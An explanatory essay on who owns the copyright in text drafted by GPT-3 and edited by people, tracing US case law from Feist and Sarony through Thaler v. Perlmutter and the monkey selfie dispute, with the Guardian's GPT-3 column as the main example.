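# Who owns text drafted by GPT-3 and edited by a human? Copyright, authorship and the role of editing

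## What does copyright protect, and how did people write with GPT-3?

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights that the law gives to the author of a work. A text's copyright owner may copy it, sell copies, perform or display it in public and create new works based on it, and may stop other people from doing any of this without permission. In the United States, the rights in a new work usually last for the author's life plus seventy years, according to *Copyright Basics*, a circular from the U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights. A text is in the public domain if its rights have ended or never arose, which means that no one owns it and anyone may copy it.

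All of this presupposes an author. In 2020 the American company OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People soon began to publish prose that GPT-3 had drafted and they had edited. Whether anyone is the author of such a text, and of which words, depends on old copyright doctrine and on what the person using GPT-3 did.

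### Originality, expression and the author

American courts decide what deserves copyright using the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory with about 7,700 white-pages listings. Feist, which published directories for larger areas, asked for a licence to use them. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's book, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copyists. The Court ruled for Feist even though the copying was not in doubt.

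It lost because the listings were not original. A work is original, the Court held, if the author created it independently instead of copying it, and if it shows at least a minimal degree of creativity. This standard is very low and does not require novelty. If two poets who know nothing of each other compose the same poem, each has a copyright. But names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which have no author, and alphabetical order is too commonplace to show any creativity. Some lower courts had protected directories anyway, as a reward for the work of compiling them (the "sweat of the brow" doctrine). The Court rejected that reasoning, so time spent editing a machine draft, i.e. the text as the model produced it, does not by itself give the editor a copyright.

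Even in an original work, copyright covers only the expression, meaning the particular words and their arrangement. Under section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, others are free to use the ideas and facts. In *Feist*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited an earlier case in which President Ford could not stop other writers from repeating the historical facts in his autobiography, but could stop them from copying his descriptions of public figures. The line between idea and expression is often hard to draw, and it matters a good deal to people whose main contribution to a text is the idea for it.

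The leading definition of an author comes from *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*, an 1884 U.S. Supreme Court case about copyright in a photograph. Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, had made a portrait called "Oscar Wilde No. 18", and a lithographic company had sold or offered for sale 85,000 copies of it. The company argued that the Constitution allows Congress to protect only the "writings" of "authors", and that a camera only reproduces what is in front of it. The Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin ...". It held that Sarony was the picture's author because it was the product of his own intellectual invention, based on findings that he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

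The judgment is narrower than its reputation suggests, because the justices expressly declined to decide whether ordinary photography is a purely mechanical process with no room for originality, as the company had argued. They added that, since no official examined a work for originality before copyright attached, it was all the more important for an author who sued to prove originality in court. They also drew support from an English decision of the year before. The owners of a London studio had sent an employee to photograph the Australian cricket team, and the English judges held that the employee was the author and that arranging for the photograph did not make the owners its authors.

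The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) cites the Sarony case as authority that using a machine as a tool does not forfeit copyright, but that the result must still contain enough human expression. The second point applies the human authorship requirement, the rule that copyright protects only expression that a human created.

### Holding a copyright and registering it

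Copyright arises automatically when an author fixes an original work, e.g. by writing it down or saving a file. Registration is voluntary and requires sending the U.S. Copyright Office an application, a fee and a copy of the work. But the owner of an American work cannot sue for infringement until the Office has registered the claim or refused it. A certificate obtained within five years of publication counts as prima facie evidence, which means a court will presume the copyright valid until the other side shows otherwise. Early registration also lets the owner seek statutory damages (sums a court can award without proof of actual loss) and lawyers' fees.

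So whether a work has copyright does not depend on whether the Copyright Office registers it. Readers of news reports about AI and copyright easily miss this, because many of the disputes are about what the Office will register.

### Works made from other works

An editor starts from an existing text. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines two categories of new work made from existing material.

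A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as an English translation of a French novel. The definition also covers "editorial revisions" and annotations, provided that the changes as a whole amount to an original work of authorship. A compilation is a work whose originality lies in how someone selected, coordinated or arranged existing material. The standard textual example is an anthology of poems, whose editor chooses and orders the poems but need not have written any of them.

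Section 103(b) of the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* (2014) limits the copyright in either kind of work to what its own author contributed. The translator owns the English wording but has no claim to the French original. The anthologist owns the choice and order of the poems, and any poems already in the public domain stay there. In *Feist*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the copyright in a factual compilation "thin" because a competitor may take the contents as long as the competing work does not use the same selection and arrangement.

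### How GPT-3 produced text

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3 as an "autoregressive" model with 175 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. "Autoregressive" means that the model extends a text one step at a time, feeding each step back in as input for the next. The user typed a prompt, which might be an instruction or simply the beginning of a document. The prompt reached the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-3 computed a probability for every token that might come next. The software drew one of them at random according to those probabilities, added it to the end of the text and ran the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the probability of a continuation w₁, w₂, …, wₙ is

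P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

The user could adjust the draw. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At 1 they stay as the model computed them, and close to 0 the software nearly always picks the most likely token. Nucleus sampling discards the least likely tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The road was" the model gives "long" a probability of 0.60, "empty" 0.25, "dark" 0.10 and "purple" 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.9, the software keeps the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities total at least 0.9, here the first three. It drops "purple", rescales the others to about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, and draws. Two runs would then pick the same word a little under half the time. If every choice had these odds, the chance that both runs agreed on twenty tokens in a row would be less than one in two million.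 In real prose many tokens are close to certain, so two runs will agree more often than that, but after their first different token each run is continuing a different text.

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that ended with a title, "Shadows on the Way", and the name of the poet Wallace Stevens. They generated four poems at temperature 1 with a cut-off of 0.9, and published all four without editing or selection. One is a first-person meditation on colours, another describes a small town where everyone knows each other's quarrels, and a third describes a deserted road in the mountains. The person who typed the prompt had chosen the title and the poet to imitate, but could not have known which of these poems would come back. The variety came partly from the settings, and a lower temperature would have reduced it. The U.S. Copyright Office described the same behaviour in the systems of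 2025. It said that the output may change from one request to the next even if the prompt does not, and that systems that let a user fix the random starting point still cannot always guarantee an identical result.

Brown and colleagues asked American readers whether news articles of about 200 words were written by a human or a model. The readers were right about 86% of the time when the model was deliberately bad, but about 52% of the time for the full-sized GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was again 52% for articles of around 500 words. The results suggest that a judge who simply reads an edited text will not see where the machine draft stops and the editing starts. But the readers were ordinary people recruited online who were not allowed to look anything up, so the experiment does not rule out detection by software or an expert.

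OpenAI and its competitors have since replaced GPT-3 with far stronger models, but the legal question has not changed. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office applied *Feist* and the Sarony case to current systems and concluded that no new legislation was needed.

### Generating, choosing, splicing, editing

The best-known early example of this workflow is an opinion column that the Guardian ran under GPT-3's name in September 2020. Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, interviewed Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor who commissioned it. She and Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, prompted GPT-3 for a 500-word op-ed, in simple and concise language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. They also supplied an introduction in which the supposed robot promised not to destroy humanity. Porr generated eight articles because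 the quality of GPT-3's output varied, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking into one.

An account from RMIT, an Australian university, also gives the number of versions as eight and quotes the editors as saying that they cut lines and paragraphs and changed the order in some places. Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that the newspaper treats human contributors in the same way. That may well be true of the editing, but a human contributor does not usually send in eight versions of a column for the editor to choose from, and would be the author of whatever remained after the cuts.

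The Next Web (2020) complained that the Guardian had published neither the full outputs nor a record of its edits, making it hard to judge whether the model or the editors were mainly responsible for the result. Charlie Beckett, a professor of media at the London School of Economics, also told Tobitt that he would have liked to see the raw material.

Other people worked in smaller steps. In *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, a blogger gave a later version of GPT-3 a title and a key sentence, tidied up the paragraph it returned, and submitted the edited text again with a new key sentence. Five or six rounds produced a five-paragraph essay. The finished text includes the blogger's own sentences, and each correction became part of the next prompt. The blogger had also set the software to generate eighteen candidates each time and return the one it scored highest, so at that stage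 the selection was automatic, whereas Fontanella-Khan had selected text by hand.

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* required anyone who published a text written partly with its models to explain the relative roles of drafting and editing, for example in a foreword, and not to present the text as wholly human or wholly machine-made. It offered a stock statement in which the author declares that GPT-3 produced part of the draft, that they then "reviewed, edited, and revised" the wording until satisfied with it, and that they alone are responsible for the published text. Weiland and Bradford, in *Who Owns AI-Generated Intellectual Property… from AI’s Perspective*, printed the statement almost word for word in a footnote to their mock interview with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which they also listed as a third author. The statement tells readers that GPT-3 was used, but it is nearly useless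 as evidence of authorship because it applies equally to a writer who replaced every sentence and one who moved a comma.

Suppose a rival newspaper had reprinted the Guardian's column and the Guardian had sued in an American court. Under *Feist*, the Guardian would have had to prove that it owned a valid copyright and that the rival had copied original elements of the work. The court would have had to decide whether anyone is the author of a sentence that GPT-3 produced and the editors left alone, whatever OpenAI's terms of use promised its customers. It would also have had to decide whether the brief and the opening lines gave Porr and Fontanella-Khan authorship of the output. Picking passages from eight drafts somewhat resembles compiling an anthology, but it is less clear whether cutting and reordering them adds enough to count as original revision. If the rival had copied only a paragraph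 that no editor had touched, it is also unclear whether it would have taken anything the Guardian owned, and who would have had to prove where the paragraph came from while the eight drafts remained unpublished.

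## Can a machine be the author of a text?

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, claimed that his own program was the author of a picture. He lost at every stage of *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, his suit against Shira Perlmutter, then the head of the U.S. Copyright Office. The Copyright Act protects pictures and texts alike as "original works of authorship", so the courts' reading of "author" also applies to prose produced by GPT-3.

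### The application and the refusals

Thaler's program, the Creativity Machine, generated an image that he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". In his application to register it, included in the Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022), he named the Creativity Machine as the author, described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" and claimed the copyright for himself through "Ownership of the machine". The appeal court later dated the application to 19 May 2019, but the form is dated 3 November 2018 and lists 19 May 2019 as the "Registration Decision Date".

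The Copyright Office refused to register the picture on 12 August 2019 for lack of human authorship, and Thaler asked it twice to reconsider. His lawyer, Ryan Abbott, agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the requirement was unconstitutional and had no basis in statute or case law. He conceded that machines cannot own property, and asked the Office to list the machine as author and give the copyright to the machine's owner. He also pointed out that the Office knew about the Creativity Machine only because Thaler had disclosed it, and that a less honest applicant could have registered such a picture by naming themselves as the author. He was right that the rule is hard to enforce, and the same is true for prose, but this does not make the machine an author. The Office refused again on 30 March 2020, and its Review Board, the last stage of appeal inside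 the Office, refused on 14 February 2022.

Thaler sued. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the refusal and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She reasoned that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and that machines need no encouragement. She also noted that the 1909 Copyright Act allowed a "person" to secure copyright, and that Congress meant to keep the same standard of authorship when it replaced that Act in 1976. The word "person" is weaker evidence than it looks, since lawyers often use it to include companies.

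In court Thaler said for the first time that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". Howell refused to consider this, because a court that reviews an agency's decision normally considers only the facts the agency had. Thaler had told the Office that he was the machine's user and programmer, but he had never told it that he directed the making of this picture. From then on the case was about a work with no human contribution.

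### What the Copyright Act assumes about authors

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit affirmed Howell's ruling on 18 March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 130 F.4th 1039 (full opinion on Justia). The Act does not define "author", so Judge Millett, writing for all three judges, looked at what the rest of the Act assumes about authors.

| Section | What it provides | Why a machine does not fit, according to the court |
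|---|---|---|
| 201(a) | The copyright belongs at first to the author | A machine cannot own property |
| 302(a) | Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years | A machine has no "life" in this sense |
| 203(a)(2) | When an author dies, the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the right to cancel certain transfers | A machine has no spouse or heirs |
| 204(a) | The owner must sign a document to transfer the copyright | A machine has no signature and no legal capacity to give one |
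| 104(a) | Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile | A machine has neither |
| 101 | The authors of a joint work intend to merge their contributions | A machine has no mind and intends nothing |

Millett added that wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, such as a computer whose owner can have it repaired. If "author" could mean a machine, the Act's rules about an author's widow and grandchildren would also apply to machines.

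Some of these points are much weaker than others. Section 104(a) protects unpublished works *regardless of* nationality and domicile, so an author with neither seems to cause no difficulty. The signature rule applies to the owner of a copyright, who need not be the author. The point about intention comes from the definition of joint works, and a person writing alone does not have to intend every feature of the result. Ghosh, a commentator interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025), acknowledged that copyright has no general requirement of intent.

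Millett relied on the provisions taken together and said expressly that none of them states a necessary condition for being an author. Many authors have no children, and married American women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books although the law barred them from owning the copyrights. The second example somewhat weakens her first point, because it means that someone who could not own property could still be an author. Her argument is that humans as a class have all the attributes in the table and machines have none, so the human reading fits the Act as a whole much better. This is convincing as an account of what Congress meant. It shows that Congress would have to write a new law to recognise machine authors, but not that such a law would be incoherent.

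The court also inferred from history that "author" already had a settled, human meaning when Congress used the word in 1976. In 1966 the Register of Copyrights told Congress that computers were raising "difficult questions of authorship", and that the crucial one was whether a work was basically human, with the computer as an "assisting instrument". The Office's 1973 manual required a work to owe its origin to "a human agent". A commission that Congress set up in 1974 concluded in 1978 that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, was an "inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do.

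In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which he later filed with the Supreme Court, Abbott dismissed the 1966 report as the "musings of a former Register". The Register did pose a question rather than lay down a rule, but was contrasting human authorship with works that a machine had "conceived and executed", and evidently did not expect such works to qualify. The commission's final report is more awkward for the court because it came out two years after the Act. Millett answered that the report reflected what people already thought in 1976, and that nobody at the commission's earlier meetings had suggested that a computer could be an author.

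The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observed that the commission's description of computers may no longer be accurate. It fits GPT-3 badly, since the same prompt can produce several quite different poems. This does not affect the court's conclusion, which concerns what Congress meant by a word in 1976, but it may matter for the human user's claim to authorship. The user is the obvious author of the output if the computer does only what the user directs, but the claim needs a separate argument if the computer does more.

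### If a company can be an author, why not a machine?

Thaler's most serious objection was that American law already recognizes authors that are not human. Something employees create as part of their job is a work made for hire, and under section 201(b) the employer "is considered the author". The same applies to certain commissioned works if both sides sign an agreement saying so. The employer is often a company, and courts have long treated companies as authors.

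Abbott argued that Congress had designed the Act with non-human authors in mind. The copyright in a work made for hire lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first, regardless of anyone's lifespan. No one can use section 203 to cancel a transfer of that copyright, because the right to cancel exists largely to benefit an author's family, and a company has no family.

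The court based its answer on the word "considered". A human employee creates the work, and the author's rights pass instantly, by operation of law, to the employer. The court said that if Congress had thought companies were authors in the ordinary sense, it would have written that they "are" the author.

That reading relies heavily on one verb, but Abbott's own examples support the court. Where Congress wanted a non-human to hold an author's rights, it said so, and it wrote separate rules on how long the rights last and whether anyone can cancel a transfer. It did neither for machines. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) also pointed out that a human is still involved at the start, because only a human creator can take a job or sign the agreement. Abbott's examples do undermine Millett's remark that the Act "makes no sense" if an author is not a human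 being, since it works well enough with a company as the author.

Abbott also argued from the text of section 102(b), which lists things that copyright does not cover, such as ideas and procedures. Machine-made works are not on the list, and he took this as a sign that Congress had chosen not to exclude them. But the list only limits how far the protection of an "original work of authorship" extends, so a work needs an author before the list becomes relevant.

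### Employees and joint authors

Thaler also tried to apply the employment rule directly by arguing that the Creativity Machine was his employee. IPWatchdog's *Thaler Loses AI-Authorship Fight at U.S. Copyright Office* (2022) reports that the Review Board had already rejected this argument on the ground that a machine cannot enter into a binding contract, either to take a job or to accept a commission. Howell added that the Act defines an employee's work by reference to "his or her employment", and that those pronouns refer only to human beings.

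The D.C. Circuit's more basic reason was that the employment rule applies only to works of authorship, and authorship requires a human. The rule can move an author's rights from an employee to an employer, but without an author, there are no rights to move. So if Fontanella-Khan edited the Guardian's GPT-3 column as an employee, the newspaper could claim her contribution under American law, but it could not claim GPT-3's sentences by treating GPT-3 as an employee too.

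Someone who edited a machine draft might prefer to call the model a co-author. Joint authors co-own the copyright in the whole work. If the model counted as a joint author, the editor would have a share in every sentence, including those they hadn't changed.

The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the idea that a person and a model can be joint authors in its 2025 report. A joint work needs at least two authors, and a model is not an author because it is not human. Joint authors must also intend to merge their contributions into one work, and the Office cited a submission in which Columbia University's Kernochan Center argued that machines cannot form that intention. Either ground is enough, so someone who persuaded a court that a future model had intentions would still lose because the model would not be human. Courts also generally require each joint author to contribute something that copyright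 could protect on its own, and a purely machine-generated draft does not meet that requirement. The copyright term does not fit a model either, because it lasts until seventy years after the last surviving author dies, and a model has no date of death.

Two humans can still be joint authors of a text they made with a model. Porr and Fontanella-Khan could be joint authors of the Guardian column if each contributed enough expression and they meant to combine their contributions. Weiland and Bradford listed ChatGPT as the third author of their article, but this gave it no rights under American copyright law.

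### What the courts left undecided

On 9 October 2025, Abbott asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The government waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response anyway, and on 2 March 2026 it refused to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2026). Vadum (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI* that the order was unsigned and unexplained, and that no justice dissented.

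The Supreme Court chooses its cases and can decline one even if it doubts the decision below, so its refusal was not a ruling on the merits. The Department of Justice had given it a reason to decline this one by arguing that the case presented only the narrow question of whether a machine can itself be an author. Abbott accepted in his petition that the Court might still overturn the Office's test in a later case.

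Other federal appeals courts do not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, but none has accepted a non-human author. The Seventh Circuit held in a 2011 case about a garden that authors must be human, and the Ninth Circuit suggested the same in earlier cases about a monkey and celestial beings.

The courts did not decide how much a human must contribute. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) called the case "an easy case making good law", and it was easy because Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution. Millett acknowledged disagreements about where the Copyright Office has drawn the line in other applications, but called them "neither here nor there" when the only listed author was a machine. She did not consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had built and used the program, since he had not properly preserved it. *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which a user of an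 image generator filed in Colorado in 2024, more directly raises the question of whether the user is an author.

The D.C. Circuit also declined to say whether the Constitution requires human authors. If it does, Congress cannot give copyright to machine-made works by amending the Act. Mayer Brown noted that, for now, Congress can still try.

The court held that a human being must author a work "in the first instance". This phrase fits the court's account of works made for hire, in which a human creates the work and a company then acquires the author's rights. It probably does not refer to the order of drafting, which could otherwise worry people who edit GPT-3 texts, because the model writes first. Millett also said that the human authorship rule does not prohibit copyright in work made "by or with the assistance of artificial intelligence", provided that the author is the person who created,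 operated or used the system. She did not say what that person must do to become the author.

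## Is a GPT-3 text like the monkey's selfie?

Other supposed authors had failed before Thaler's machine because they were not human. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit considered a monkey that had photographed itself. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the same court considered a book said to have been composed by celestial beings. *Naruto* is far better known, but *Urantia* is the more useful precedent for someone who edits a machine draft.

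### Two accounts of the photographs

In 2011 David Slater, a British wildlife photographer, spent three days photographing crested black macaques in a national park in North Sulawesi, Indonesia. Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, retells Slater's account in *The monkey selfie* (2016). On the second day Slater followed a troop of 25 macaques until they stopped to rest. He set up a camera with a self-timer, and they took it away. After he got it back, he wanted to photograph their faces close up with a wide-angle lens, but they were too nervous to let him near. So he put the camera on a tripod, set the autofocus, motor drive and flash, and moved away. The macaques came back, pressed the buttons and bared their teeth at their reflections in the lens. In half an hour the camera took hundreds of pictures, most of them out of focus. Slater picked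 out three especially good ones, and the Daily Mail published the story.

Other people described much less planning. *Who really owns a monkey's selfie?* (Scuiletti, 2014) says that a macaque took the camera while Slater was looking the other way. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that he had left it unattended. Slater told newspapers at the time that the monkey had taken hundreds of pictures "by the time I got my camera back", which fits a loose camera slightly better than one on a tripod. No court took evidence on the point, and Slater was the only human witness, as *Can the monkey selfie case teach us anything about copyright law?* (Guadamuz, 2018) points out.

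A user uploaded one of the pictures to Wikimedia Commons, a library of free images. Slater asked Wikimedia to remove it, and Wikimedia refused. The Signpost (2014), Wikipedia's own newspaper, reported the refusal when the foundation published a list of such requests. The notice beside the picture said that it was in the public domain because a non-human animal had made it, so it had no human author. Consumerist's *Wikimedia* (2014) reprinted Slater's reply: "A monkey pressed the button, but I did all the setting up." He also said that the picture represented about a year of work. *Monkey see, monkey do* puts his estimate of his lost income at about £10,000. Under *Feist*, neither the work nor the loss would have helped him in an American court.

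On 19 August 2014, the U.S. Copyright Office released a draft of the new edition of its manual, the Compendium. Under the draft, the Office would register only works created by human beings, and its first example of a work it would refuse was "a photograph taken by a monkey", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Monkey selfies can’t be copyrighted, federal office decides* (2014). The full list in WGBH's *Who Owns a Monkey's Selfie?* (2014) also includes a mural painted by an elephant, driftwood smoothed by the ocean, and a song whose applicant names the Holy Spirit as its author.

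Newspapers treated this as a ruling against Slater, but the example is only six words long and does not cover a photographer who set up the camera for the monkey. In *The monkey selfie*, Guadamuz added that the manual is not law and that Slater had registered several of the pictures with the Office in 2012.

### What the courts decided

In September 2015 the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and Antje Engelhardt, who had studied the macaques for over a decade, sued Slater, his company and Blurb, the website he had used to publish a book of the pictures. They sued on behalf of a male macaque they called Naruto, as his "next friends", people who bring a case for someone unable to bring it. They alleged that Naruto had taken the pictures by "independent, autonomous action", and that he understood the connection between pressing the shutter release, the noise it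 made and the change in his reflection. They wanted the defendants' profits and the right to administer Naruto's copyright. It was never certain that Naruto was the macaque who took the pictures. Wikimedia had described the photographer as female, and Guadamuz recalls judges and lawyers discussing the question at the appeal hearing.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, Judge William Orrick had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true, including that Naruto had made the pictures without help. He still dismissed the case, *Naruto v. David John Slater et al* (2016), in the Northern District of California on 28 January 2016. He noted that the Copyright Act does not mention animals, that earlier courts had referred to authors as "persons" or "human beings", and that the Compendium listed a photograph taken by a monkey as an example of a work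 that cannot be registered. He concluded that Naruto was "not an 'author' within the meaning of the Copyright Act". PETA objected that this ignored the public's great interest in animal art, and Orrick told it to take that argument to Congress and the President.

PETA appealed, and after the hearing it settled with Slater. He agreed to give 25 percent of future revenue from the photograph to charities that protect macaques and their habitat in Indonesia, the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement in selfie case* reported. The two sides asked the appeal judges to drop the case and erase Orrick's ruling. The judges refused, noting that Naruto was not a party to the settlement and that PETA seemed to be using him as a pawn.

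In April 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Naruto on a narrower ground than Orrick's. The judges thought an earlier case about whales and dolphins was wrongly decided, but it bound them to accept that an animal can meet the Constitution's requirements for bringing a lawsuit. Under the same precedent, however, an animal can sue under a particular statute only if Congress plainly said so, and Congress did not say so in the Copyright Act. The judges also pointed to the Act's rules about an author's children, widow and widower, as the D.C. Circuit later did against Thaler. A third judge agreed that Naruto had to lose but would have dismissed the appeal without interpreting the Copyright Act, reasoning that PETA had no standing to speak for Naruto.

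Orrick held that a monkey is not an author, and the appeal court held that a monkey cannot sue. Neither decided whether Slater owned the pictures or whether they were in the public domain. According to Mondaq's *Monkey See, Monkey Sue Doesn't Fly Under US Copyright Law*, PETA argued that the author is typically whoever "sets up and snaps the shutter", and Slater's lawyers answered that he had done the setting up. But Slater could win without proving this, because the case would end if Naruto had no claim.

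The U.S. Copyright Office blurred this in its 2025 report by saying the Ninth Circuit had held that the photographs could not be protected by copyright. The Office had been more careful in its earlier registration guidance (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023), where it cited the court's remarks about widows and children but noted that the judges had decided the case on other grounds.

### If no human made it, does no one own it?

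Wikimedia reasoned that the macaque was not human, so the picture had no human author and no one owned it. The same argument could be made about GPT-3's prose. But even if a monkey or a model cannot be an author, a person involved may still be one, as Sarony was when he made his photograph with a camera. Wikimedia's argument therefore also depended on Slater having contributed nothing that counts toward authorship, which he disputed. Thaler's case was simpler because he had told the Copyright Office that his machine worked alone.

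Applying the monkey case to a sentence that GPT-3 produced and an editor left unchanged requires assuming that neither the prompt nor the decision to keep the sentence made anyone its author. That may well be true, but the monkey case does not establish it.

The comparison also works badly for a text as a whole. A photograph is taken in a single exposure, so it is natural to expect one answer to who took it. But an edited article can contain one paragraph straight from the model, another that the editor rewrote and a third that the editor wrote from scratch. Wikimedia's reasoning can apply at most to the first.

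### Arranging the shot and writing the prompt

Slater's best argument is that he chose the lens, camera position, focus and flash before the macaques came back, then waited to see what would happen. A GPT-3 user similarly chooses a subject, style, length and temperature, then waits for the text.

People who wanted copyright in AI output gave the U.S. Copyright Office a similar comparison, citing nature photographs taken with a stationary camera, whose owner cannot control when an animal steps into the frame. The Office accepted that such photographs can be copyrighted. It said the protection rests mainly on the angle, location, speed and exposure that the photographer chose when setting up the camera, and possibly on later editing. It also said that authorship depends on how much control the person had, and that a person can be an author without being able to predict the result.

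On this reasoning, Slater had a better claim than Wikimedia allowed, if his account of the tripod is true. The macaque pressed the button, but a fox that walks through the beam of a camera trap also sets off the shutter, and it is hard to see why pressing a button should matter more than breaking a beam. The macaque's role would matter much more if it had picked the camera up, because it would then have chosen the angle and the framing too. So the disagreement about whether the camera was on a tripod or lying around is legally important.

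A typical prompt gives the user less control over the text than Slater's camera setup gave him over the photograph. His choices are visible in the picture because the lens determines the perspective and the flash determines much of the light. The expression in a text is its words, and a prompt determines few of them. The U.S. Copyright Office gave the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect a recognisable poem on that subject in roughly that style, but the system will determine the rhymes, the structure and the words of each line. Temperature is a setting much like exposure, but no user could show that it produced a particular phrase. The usual prompt is more like handing the macaque a camera and asking for a cheerful self-portrait, if the macaque could understand the request.

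The user's own words are an exception if they survive into the finished text. Whoever wrote the opening lines that Porr and Fontanella-Khan supplied for the Guardian's column is the author of those lines in the ordinary way, and the comparison with the monkey's selfie doesn't apply to them.

### Choosing and retouching afterwards

Slater also went through hundreds of frames after the session and kept a few. *If a Monkey Takes a Photograph, Who Has the Copyright?* (2014), published in The Scholarly Kitchen, quotes Wikimedia's view that to claim copyright, the photographer would have had to make "substantial contributions to the ...", and would then own only the alterations. That is close to the American rule for derivative works, and it applies fairly easily to text, where the editor of a machine draft may own the edits but does not acquire the draft.

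The comparison is harder to apply to choosing, because people choose in different ways. Someone who picks one picture out of hundreds does not change it. The U.S. Copyright Office takes the same view of AI output, quoting with approval the Kernochan Center's statement that picking a single output "is not itself a creative act". Fontanella-Khan also spliced drafts together, which gave the column a selection and order that none of the drafts had. Slater's equivalent would be laying out a book of macaque pictures. He might own that layout, but it would not give him the copyright in any single picture.

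Editing a text also usually changes more than retouching a photograph does. Cropping a photograph or correcting its colours leaves the pose and expression unchanged, while a line editor can replace whole sentences until none of the model's wording is left. The text is then the editor's, apart from any structure kept from the model's draft. The monkey case doesn't establish at what point in the editing a copyright begins, because neither court considered what Slater did with the pictures after they were taken.

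### A monkey acts on its own

PETA's whole case was that Naruto had acted unaided. Nobody could plausibly say this of GPT-3, which people at OpenAI designed and trained, and which produces nothing until someone gives it a text to continue. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that generative systems in general are trained on vast quantities of works that humans wrote. Unlike a macaque's grin, which no photographer shaped, GPT-3's prose owes almost everything to human writers.

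This makes the monkey a poor analogy for a language model, but it doesn't clearly make anyone the author. The user has a better claim than Slater to have caused the work, because the model was answering a request while the macaques were playing. But causing a work doesn't amount to creating its expression, as the studio owners in the English cricket case found. OpenAI's engineers built a system that can write about nearly anything, but they didn't choose the words of the Guardian's column, just as the camera's manufacturer didn't choose Oscar Wilde's pose.

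GPT-3 learned from text that people wrote. If it reproduces a recognisable passage from a novel, that passage belongs to the novelist, and neither the user nor the editor gains any rights in it. If it has picked up only general habits of English prose, no one owns those. Its training on human writing may make the comparison with a monkey, or with driftwood, rather crude, but it is not a reason to give the copyright to the person at the keyboard.

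### Could Slater have won in Britain?

Guadamuz thinks most commentators applied the wrong country's law. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a published work originates in the country where it first appeared. A British picture agency first released Slater's photographs in the United Kingdom, so Guadamuz would apply British law, along with the European Union case law that British courts then followed.

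Under EU case law, a photograph is original if it is the "author's own intellectual creation". In *Painer*, a dispute about a portrait of an Austrian girl who was later kidnapped, the EU's Court of Justice said a photographer can show creativity by choosing the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle of view when taking the picture, and the way of developing it afterwards. In *Temple Island*, a 2012 case about a picture of a red bus on Westminster Bridge, an English judge gave a similar list that included the angle, light and exposure, the creation of the scene, and "being in the right place at the right time". Guadamuz points out that EU law does not require the photographer to press the button. Slater did enough if he set up the tripod, chose the angle and adjusted the lens.

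Guadamuz also compares Slater's pictures with selfies by an orangutan in Borneo that found a camera another photographer had left out for it. The orangutan's pictures were far worse, which he takes as support for Slater's story. This support is weak, because the pictures came from different animals and a sharp picture is not necessarily an original one.

Guadamuz concedes that his view, that the photographer owns the copyright, is not widely held. Wolters Kluwer's *Monkey business finally settled* concluded from the same dispute that non-human actors generally get no copyright, and considered this in line with European practice. That conclusion answers PETA's claim on behalf of the monkey, but not Guadamuz's claim for the photographer.

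The argument is persuasive about the setting-up if Slater's account is accurate, although the pose was the macaque's and pose is on the court's list. It is less persuasive about the choice among hundreds of frames. Here *The monkey selfie* relies on *Infopaq*, in which the Court of Justice considered eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles and said that an author shows creativity through the "choice, sequence and combination" of words. The journalists had made those choices as they wrote. Choosing among finished pictures is a different activity, and Guadamuz needs more than *Infopaq* to equate the two. Applied to a GPT-3 text, the passage favours the sceptic, because the choice and sequence of the words came from the model wherever the editor did not change them.

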